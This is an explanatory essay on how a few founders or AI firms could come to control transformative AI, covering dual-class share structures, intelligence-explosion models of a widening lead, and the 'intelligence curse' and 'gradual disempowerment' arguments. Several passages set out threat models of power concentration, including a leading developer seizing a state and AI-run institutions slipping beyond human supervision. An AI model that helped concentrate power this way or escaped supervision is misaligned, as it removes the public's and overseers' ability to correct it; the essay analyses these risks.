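# Concentrated control of transformative AI: how a few founders or firms could come to hold it, and what that would mean for everyone else

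## What control over AI means and who holds it in 2026

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few people or firms decide how the most capable AI systems work and whom they serve, and nobody else can effectively overrule them. In 2026 a small number of companies build those systems, and in several of them the founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes but own a minority of the shares. People who study the subject disagree about how much this matters. Some expect concentrated control to deprive most people of their income and political voice. Others expect competition to keep control spread out, think that fewer developers would make the technology safer, or would rather discuss the power these firms already have.

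Most of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No system has done that yet, so the worry about today's companies is partly based on a guess that whoever controls the leading systems now has a good chance of controlling the transformative ones later.

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of the rocket company SpaceX). Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Because compute is expensive and physical, outsiders can count or withhold it more easily than ideas or data.

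An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), virtually all the major Chinese developers release their models this way. OpenAI has published the weights of two models from 2025 but keeps its strongest models closed. Anthropic had released no open-weight models by August 2026.

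### Owning, directing, using and shaping

Controlling an AI company can mean any of four things. Ownership is a claim on the firm's profits and sale value. Direction is the ability to choose the firm's directors, and through them its executives and plans. Access is the ability to use the firm's models. Shaping is a say over what the models learn in training, which requests they refuse, and whose instructions they follow when two people's conflict.

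Owning a company and directing it are separate more often than one might expect. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Yet both appear among the holders of a class of Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has also created two single shares that carry great influence over the company but no right to its profits.

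Access can come with or without the power to shape a model. A hospital that pays for a closed model uses it on the developer's terms, and the developer can raise the price, alter the model or close the account. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep it and retrain it, which gives the hospital some power to shape it but no say in what the developer builds next. People who own and direct nothing can also shape a model, such as the engineers who choose its training data.

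From here on, "control" means the ability to decide how a developer trains an AI system, what purposes the system serves and who may use it. Ownership counts as control only where it brings voting rights.

The concentration of control over AI depends on both the number of firms and the number of people who control each one. Five companies, each controlled by one person, might still restrain each other by competing for customers, while a single company with no serious rival would leave everyone else dependent on it, even if a hundred people shared its decisions. Voting records show only how control is divided within a firm.

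### Power to act and power over others

AI could increase almost everyone's power to do things such as design a drug or build a bridge, and still move power over other people into fewer hands. Power over people here means the ability to make them do what they would otherwise refuse to do.

The hospital in the earlier example rents a model that reads scans, which lets it treat more patients. Over several years it stops training radiologists. It can still do more than it could at the start, but it can no longer work without the model, so the developer can dictate terms to it. People who are relaxed about narrow control tend to focus on the extra patients and those who are alarmed on the dependence, though both groups can have their facts right.

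In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four kinds of power over people. Ideological power works through beliefs and norms, economic power through production and livelihoods, military power through organised violence, and political power through the state and its laws. People can often use one kind to gain another, as when a rich donor finances a candidate, but this is unreliable, and a billionaire still has no army. AI companies in 2026 have mainly economic power, so the gravest worries about concentrated control assume that economic power can be converted into the other kinds.

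### How a minority owner gets a majority of votes

Shareholders elect directors, and directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Whoever has a majority of the votes normally controls the company, unless another body picks the directors. Many technology founders use supervoting shares, which carry more votes per share than the stock the public can buy, to keep that majority long after selling most of the company.

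The arithmetic is short. Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, each of the founder's shares carries k votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's fraction of the votes is then

v = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

and the founder has a majority whenever s is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, the common ratio, the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. In a company with 100 shares, a founder with 13 of them casts 130 votes while all the other owners together cast 87. The founder has 13% of the company and 60% of the votes.

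Meta closely resembles this example. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the voting power, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), a commentary for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. If he held all the Class B stock and nothing else, he could reach that figure by owning about an eighth of the company.

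Elon Musk owns far more of his company. He merged xAI into SpaceX early in 2026, and SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, based on excerpts from the confidential filing, describes Class B shares with ten votes each for Musk and a handful of other insiders, and Class A shares with one vote each for the public. Musk remains chief executive and chairs the nine-member board. After the listing he owned 46.4% of the shares, according to market data in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*. If all his shares were Class B and nobody else held any, he would have about 90% of the votes. His actual share is lower because other insiders also hold Class B stock. But if all his shares are Class B, he still has a majority of the votes. The other owners would need to hold about 85% of their shares in Class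 B to bring him below half, and Reuters' description of a small group of insiders rules that out.

Outvoted shareholders can sometimes still sue, but SpaceX has restricted that option too. Reuters found terms that push some disputes into arbitration and could limit shareholders' influence on board elections. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. Renta points out that Texas now lets companies stop shareholders from suing insiders unless they have a very large holding. Her organisation campaigns against such laws, so her wording is partisan, but the change in the law is a matter of record.

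Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, only if they vote together. Alphabet's annual reports have put their combined share at slightly more than half. Renta puts it at 90%, which is almost certainly too high and is close to their share of the Class B stock alone. Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one, and Class C shares carry none. A hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company day to day, and the founders hold their voting control in reserve.

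### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, however many other shares exist. A founder with ten-vote stock loses the majority after selling down to less than one eleventh of the company's shares, but Class F has no such threshold. Lichtenberg explains that each co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in the controlling vote.

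No single founder controls that vote. Each of the seven has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of the seven still in the LLC has stayed below three for 90 days.

Each founder will also own about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A stock after the offering, which carries 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes (50.1 plus seven times 1.6) while owning about 22% of the Class A stock. Their share of the whole company is even lower, because non-voting stock also counts towards ownership.

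That majority applies only to the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them, and he expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as the Class F share lasts. Who has the final say at Anthropic therefore depends on the decision and on how many of the founders agree.

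OpenAI has no founder with a voting majority. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the operating company's directors and owned roughly a quarter of the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, took no shares in that reorganisation. A small board can vote to remove him, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk cannot be removed unless they vote for it themselves.

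Two of the five companies went public only in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI still appears to be private.

| Company | Founders' share of the votes | Share classes | Board or trust | Listed or private | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
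| OpenAI | No founder majority | Foundation has a special right to appoint directors | Nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Apparently still private | OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation |
| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly: 50.1% through one share, about 61% with their own stock | A: one vote; N: none; E: staff votes on limited matters; F: the founders' share; T: the trust's share | Trust elects four of seven directors | Listed, November 2026 | Anthropic; Financial Express; The Tech Portal |
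| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin jointly: slightly over half | A: one vote; B: ten; C: none | Shareholders elect the board | Listed, 2004 | Alphabet's annual reports |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: over 60% | A: one vote; B: ten | Shareholders elect the board; Zuckerberg chairs it | Listed, 2012 | Renta |
| SpaceX/xAI | Musk: a majority if his stock is Class B, at most about 90% | A: one vote; B: ten | Board of nine; Musk chairs it | Listed, June 2026 | Reuters; Hindustan Times |

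Other investors cannot replace a founder who holds a majority of the votes, though they can complain or sell their shares. But a voting majority does not give the founder complete control over the company's AI. Shareholders vote on directors and mergers. Executives and staff pick the training data and write the rules that a model follows, and they can resist. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Governments can also overrule any of these people by law, if they choose to and if the law holds.

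None of this is unique to AI. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all new listings that year, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with excellent prospects can demand more votes, so the gap may be poor evidence that founder control helps a company. It also measures only returns to shareholders, while the worry about AI is mostly about people who hold no shares.

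### What Amodei and Altman have said

Two of the people in the table have themselves expressed concern about this concentration of control. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes him on the "certain randomness" in who ends up leading companies that may soon power much of the economy.

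Altman told another podcaster in August 2026 that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and everyone else loses a say in it. He gave a different cause, arguing that people who dread losing control of AI itself may feel bound to protect the world and give up too much liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE took this as a barely veiled reference to Amodei, who favours more government regulation. On that reading, the two men fear a similar outcome, and each could think the other's policy would lead to it.

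Such statements deserve some weight, but less than the distribution of votes. Amodei said that warning about risks is not in his company's commercial interest, which makes his warnings more credible. Eight months after that interview, however, Anthropic filed for a listing that gives its founders 50.1% of the votes. The company's defence, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure does insulate them from investors who might prefer profit to caution, but it protects them equally well if their own judgement turns out to be bad.

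Amodei and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce their ownership much more than their control. If all seven gave away 80% of their present stock, along with its votes, their combined vote would fall from about 61% to about 52%, because the Class F share would be unaffected. They could also keep the votes on stock they donate. Financial Express reports that Amodei holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares that now belong to charitable funds.

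### The argument in outline

The case for alarm has three steps. First, a few people come to decide what the most capable AI systems do. Second, because those systems can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, the few need other people less, and other people lose the leverage they had from being able to strike, resign or refuse an order. Third, people without leverage fare worse, because nobody has to share income with them or respect their wishes. Each step can fail. Rivals and open-weight models may catch up, which would keep control from narrowing to a few people. Workers and citizens may keep their leverage through law, ownership or work that machines do badly. Those in control may also treat people well without being forced to, much as many countries look after pensioners, who cannot strike. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened,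 should give all three about a one in three chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), which is far too high to ignore when the welfare of nearly everyone is at stake.

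## Whether one developer's lead grows or disappears

Founders' voting power is not enough to concentrate control of transformative AI in a few hands, because their companies still compete. One developer, or perhaps two or three, would also have to get so far ahead that customers and governments had no serious alternative. The leading developers are currently a few months apart. Several forces could widen that gap, and the strongest is potentially AI that does AI research.

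### The cost of training

Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but answering one more question with the finished model costs little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes from this that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $5 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. A firm that sells a trillion answers pays 1.5 cents for each, training included. A rival that has an equally good model but sells a tenth as many answers pays 6 cents. If both charge 3 cents, the larger firm makes 1.5 cents per answer and the rival loses 3 cents.

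Vipra and Korinek add that early entrants have an advantage, that researchers, data and chips are scarce, and that one firm can build several models more cheaply than several firms can. Customers may also supply data that helps a developer improve its next version. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the industry tips towards monopoly once this effect is strong enough. The model simplifies the economy, and nobody has measured how strong the effect would have to be in practice.

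So far no monopoly has emerged. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader, with Google DeepMind close behind and Anthropic also competing. Meta and xAI have since joined them. One likely reason there is still no monopoly is that a developer must pay the training cost again for every new model, so the money buys only a short advantage. Another is that recent models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive and so reduces the benefit of size. Vipra and Korinek allowed that a few producers might survive instead of one, and they expected strong competition among models behind the frontier.

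### Chips, electricity and money

The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate, the stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a developer that only doubles its compute in a year loses about 40% of its share of the world total.

Few suppliers can make the most advanced chips, and new data centres need sites and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from The Economist according to which local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such obstacles slow the leader, but they also protect any firm that already has its sites and power.

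A concentrated supply chain does not prove that any firm in it has market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a few firms may dominate simply because they are more efficient. It matters more whether a developer turned away by one supplier can go to another.

Revenue creates its own feedback loop, in which a better model brings in more money, which buys more compute, which helps produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside individual firms. They put developers' revenue growth at around threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable outlier. But they also point out that most of the spending is funded by investors rather than sales, which weakens the link between today's lead and tomorrow's. The share offerings of SpaceX and Anthropic could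 each pay for a great deal of catching up, and Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits. The danger is that investors might decide one firm has won and all back it.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what individual developers spend on running AI for their own research, or on how their total research spending has changed over time. They do cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90% going into experiments. A competitor that learns the results can skip many of those experiments, so the first firm to reach a given level of capability spends much more than the second.

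### How much AI research AI already does

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by improving AI research. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Most evidence about how far the loop has progressed comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change from chatbots that wrote snippets to agents that write whole files, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises Anthropic's figures. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced an OpenAI chart on his blog.

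| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by its model Claude | 80%, up from under 5% before its coding agent | Self-reported; *RSI Is the New AGI* |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported; Cunningham and colleagues |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, 50% for models released in 2025 | Self-reported; Cunningham and colleagues |
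| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff credit to Claude | About fourfold | Self-reported staff survey; Cunningham and colleagues |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | Self-reported; Cunningham and colleagues |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | Self-reported; Willison |

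Most of these numbers measure activity, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily had eight times as many good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a testing organisation, surveyed technical workers, who estimated their own gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold.

METR has also run a more direct test, according to the news site The Decoder. It was based on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 of compute, and they made it only slightly faster. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to robots that pick low-hanging apples, which save people time at first, but then the easy apples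 run out.

The OpenAI chart shows spending per researcher rising steeply in late July. Willison's best guess is that staff got access then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had the model for weeks before the public did. Rankings of released models would then understate a firm's lead in the models its own staff can use, which is the lead that matters most for research.

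### How often the lead has changed

The best evidence that leads disappear comes from the past few years. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest stay in that period was just over three months.

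These counts exaggerate the turnover among firms, because a developer often replaces its own model. The first five record-holders in Epoch AI's list of reasoning models were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. OpenAI built all of them except Gemini, so the top model changed four times but the top firm only twice. Some changes may also be noise. In April 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160, with margins of error larger than the differences between them. Scores this close are also evidence of competition.

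Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index. But the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The real lag may therefore be closer to half a year, though the frontier moves in jumps and any average depends on when one measures it. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

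### How four months could become forty

All of this turnover happened while developers were progressing at roughly similar speeds. Suppose instead that two developers are following the same path, four months apart, and that each speeds up tenfold once its AI can do most of its research.

The leader reaches the threshold first and, over the next four months, makes as much progress as it would previously have made in forty. The follower then reaches the threshold and speeds up too. It is still four months behind on the calendar, but its systems are now behind by forty months of progress at the old pace. In general, the capability gap is the calendar gap multiplied by the speed-up.

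At 14 index points a year, four months of progress is a little under 5 points and forty months is about 47. GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 were about 33 points apart. Today a follower four months behind offers customers a reasonable substitute, but in the example its model would be more outdated than GPT-4 was in the spring of 2026.

The history of turnover shows that followers can make up a few months at normal speed. In an intelligence explosion, though, the leader might gain ten months of progress every month, and that history doesn't show that a follower still working at normal speed could overtake it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

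The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic. Anyone who stole the leader's trained parameters would close the forty-month gap at once. Copying the leader in other ways is slower but more often legal. A follower can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, as the builders of the open model Alpaca had done by 2023. It can read published research and hire the leader's staff. It can also rent the leader's model to do its own research, and might then reach the threshold early.

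The leader can block some of these routes by publishing less and keeping its best model for internal use, though it would lose sales. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. A follower with few chips would therefore gain less from a leaked idea, and it could also run fewer copies of a stolen model.

### When a lead feeds on itself

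In the example the speed-up happens once and then stops, and the gap stops growing with it. A continuing feedback loop could be worse. Ord examines a standard equation for such loops,

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is capability, t is time, k is a constant, and r says how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. The fate of a four-month lead depends on r.

If r is one half, capability eventually grows with the square of time. A leader eight months in is four times as capable as a follower four months in, but after another three years it is only about 21% more capable. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by the same ratio forever. If r is 2, each developer's capability heads towards infinity on a fixed date. A month before the leader's date, it is five times as capable as the follower, and a week before, about 18 times.

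Nobody expects capability to actually become infinite, and Ord argues that even approaching infinity is harder than this equation implies. Improvement happens in rounds, because each system takes time to build its successor, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite however much each round adds. He thinks such a minimum is very likely.

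He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through three phases. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people, continue exponentially at machine speed, then level off at some limit. If two developers followed this path, the leader's advantage would grow in the first phase, stay at a constant ratio in the second, and shrink in the third as the follower reached the same limit. The lead would be temporary, but it might last long enough for the leader to make it permanent by other means, such as seizing a state.

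Ord acknowledges that his argument offers only limited comfort, because a tenfold speed-up without any explosion would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a developer added no more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when r exceeds 1.

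Their calculation needs three numbers. The first is the return to research. Developers' algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, which gives a return of about 1. The second is how much efficiency adds to capability, and here the data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 index points. The third, which nobody knows well, is how much each extra point of capability adds to research. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

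1 × 6.5 × (gain in research per index point) > 1

The gain per point therefore has to be more than about 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, which is the staff survey figure they think is too high. Even so, the gain is only about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

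On this estimate, a lead in know-how would not yet widen by itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the tools improved enormously, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. They call the calibration very rough. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback can change later.

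Much of the remaining disagreement is about compute. If AI systems doing research still need to run large experiments, a million of them will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. A compute bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would also give the advantage to whichever firm had the most chips, so it may ease worries about speed more than worries about concentration.

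Progress could also accelerate in only some areas. AI can check its own work in coding and mathematics much more easily than in running a company or persuading a parliament. A developer might then have a huge lead in software and an ordinary one in everything else.

Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), list these and other reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. They find none of the evidence overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Forecasts differ widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both forecasts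 could be right, since AI might build its successor without progress speeding up much.

### Could one firm outgrow the rest of the world?

A firm with a growing lead could keep growing faster than everyone else until it produced most of the world's output and everyone else depended on it, without needing to seize anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) supply the main premise of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, though they do not make the argument for a single firm. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth.

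If a firm that produces 0.1% of world output doubled its production every year while everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would produce half of the world's output in a little over ten years. If it tripled its production every year, roughly the rate at which developers' revenue has grown, it would take about six and a half years.

The weakest assumption is that the firm can keep this up. A company that sells AI services relies on customers who can pay for them, and it must buy chips, land and electricity from suppliers who grow richer as it expands. To escape these limits, the firm would have to stop selling its best AI and use that AI to run its own mines, power stations and factories, which would make it a very different business from any AI company in 2026.

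Developers also capture little of the value their models create. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found the benefit to chatbot users substantially exceeds the firms' revenue. AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A developer could make rapid progress on tests for years before it accounted for even 1% of world output.

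Rivals are another obstacle. If a second firm follows the same path four months later and both triple in size each year, the leader will always be about 44% larger. That is a comfortable lead, but both firms would be very large. To outgrow everyone else, a single firm would need its growth rate to keep rising as it grew, or it would have to stop the follower from copying it.

Governments would also have plenty of warning, because a firm on its way to half of world output must first pass 5%, and it would already be impossible to overlook at that size. A state could tax the firm, break it up, take it over or even cut off its electricity. The argument that a firm could outgrow the rest of the world is therefore strongest if the firm grows too fast for governments to respond, or if they have already become unable or unwilling to act against it.

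## What changes when governments and firms no longer need workers

Once a government no longer needs most of its citizens, it may be less willing to restrain a dominant AI firm. Today people work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives those in power a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Transformative AI could remove that reason. Two works from 2025 argue that most people would then lose their influence, though they disagree about who would gain it.

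### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as taxpayers or employees, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools because educated people earn more. A technology company that is short of engineers offers them high salaries and perks such as laundry service.

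Suppose an AI system can do a junior analyst's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring juniors first, because that is easier than firing anyone. Later, perhaps during a recession, they expect firms to lay off the juniors they have, and then more and more senior managers as the systems improve. Income tax revenue falls along with wages, and the state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Educating people no longer brings in enough tax to cover what the state spends on schools. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals and neglect their citizens.

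Some jobs may stay human because customers want a human, and teaching is the usual example. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. That doesn't follow in a democracy, where parents vote. Their better argument is about competition between countries. A state that spends its AI taxes on a generous basic income may fall behind one that spends them on more AI.

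### Gradual disempowerment

In Drago and Laine's account, powerful actors understand what they are doing and benefit from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that nobody has to intend and in which even the owners of AI may lose control.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is a side effect of being needed. For example, shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this side effect matters more than deliberate action, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

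Each decision in the process makes sense on its own. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments beats a competitor that waits for a manager's approval. A minister asks an AI system what a law means, then how to draft one, and after some years few people can follow the legislation without AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would correct another. If the state replaces lost wages with payments from AI profits, for instance, people come to rely on it for income just as it stops needing them.

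In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument is weak where it moves from delegating decisions to losing control. An owner who lets AI run a factory still owns it and can change the instructions, unless the business has become too fast or complicated to supervise. A second objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress by provoking strict regulation or leaving firms short of customers.

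### Losing bargaining power without becoming poor

Whether workers lose income, influence or both depends largely on how easily machines can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. A standard production function that builds it in is

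Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, a is the weight of capital in production and σ is the elasticity. With σ = 2 and a = 0.4, and with k for capital per worker, the labour share, which is the fraction of income that goes to workers, comes to

0.6 / (0.4√k + 0.6)

If k starts at 1, the labour share is 60%. If k rises a hundredfold, √k is 10 and the labour share falls to 0.6/4.6, or about 13%. Yet the wage, which equals what one more worker adds to output, rises to 4.6 times its starting level. Output per worker rises to 21 times its starting level, and capital owners' income to 46 times.

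Workers in this example become much richer but also much easier to do without. At the start, a general strike would reduce output by 84%. After the hundredfold rise, it would reduce output by 24%, and the owners could wait for it to end. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions, with output and wages as multiples of their starting levels.

| Case | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share | Output lost in a general strike |
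|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, elasticity 2 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 84% |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 99% | 100% |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 2 | 21 | 4.6 | 13% | 24% |
| The same, with capital's weight raised to 0.95 | 91 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 times the capital, perfect substitutes | 41 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The second row is closest to the historical record. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, adding machines makes workers relatively scarcer and raises their share of income. The alarming rows therefore all require AI to change a long-standing pattern.

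In the fourth row, technology also shifts production towards machines, and the wage falls by a fifth while output rises 91-fold. Krugman explains that the economist David Ricardo came to believe during the Industrial Revolution that technology strongly biased towards capital can push wages down even as it raises national output. Economists still dispute whether this happened at the time.

### When machines can do every job

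Trammell and Patel think advanced robots and AI will eventually be able to replace labour completely. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%. Income would be about as unequal as wealth. The Gini scale runs from 0, which is perfect equality, to 1, which means one person has everything. American income before redistribution scores 0.42 and American wealth 0.75. The highest national income score on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

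This does not determine what happens to wages. In the table's perfect-substitutes case, the wage stays where it began because a worker still produces as much as before. But no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job, so the wage falls if that machine keeps getting cheaper. A growing share of income could also go to the owners of land and other fixed resources. Drago and Laine quote AI researcher Matthew Barnett's guess that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

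Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that AI will replace workers completely. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may greatly reduce labour's share of income, but argues that the share can reach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if investors keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however many machines already exist. Fast progress reduces their returns by making older machines obsolete.

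The example with elasticity 2 illustrates his point, if we read its returns as yearly rates. The return on capital starts at 40% and falls as machines accumulate, but never below 16%. Suppose savers want 4% for waiting and machines lose 10% of their value each year. Investors then need a 14% return, which they can always get, so capital grows forever and the labour share goes to zero. If faster progress makes machines lose 16% a year, investors need 20%. Saving then stops once capital per worker has risen 36-fold, and the labour share settles at 20%.

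Albrecht has good grounds for doubting that labour's share of income will reach zero, but workers would lose much of their leverage even if it only fell to 20%. A general strike would then reduce output by 36%, less than half the reduction it would cause at the start.

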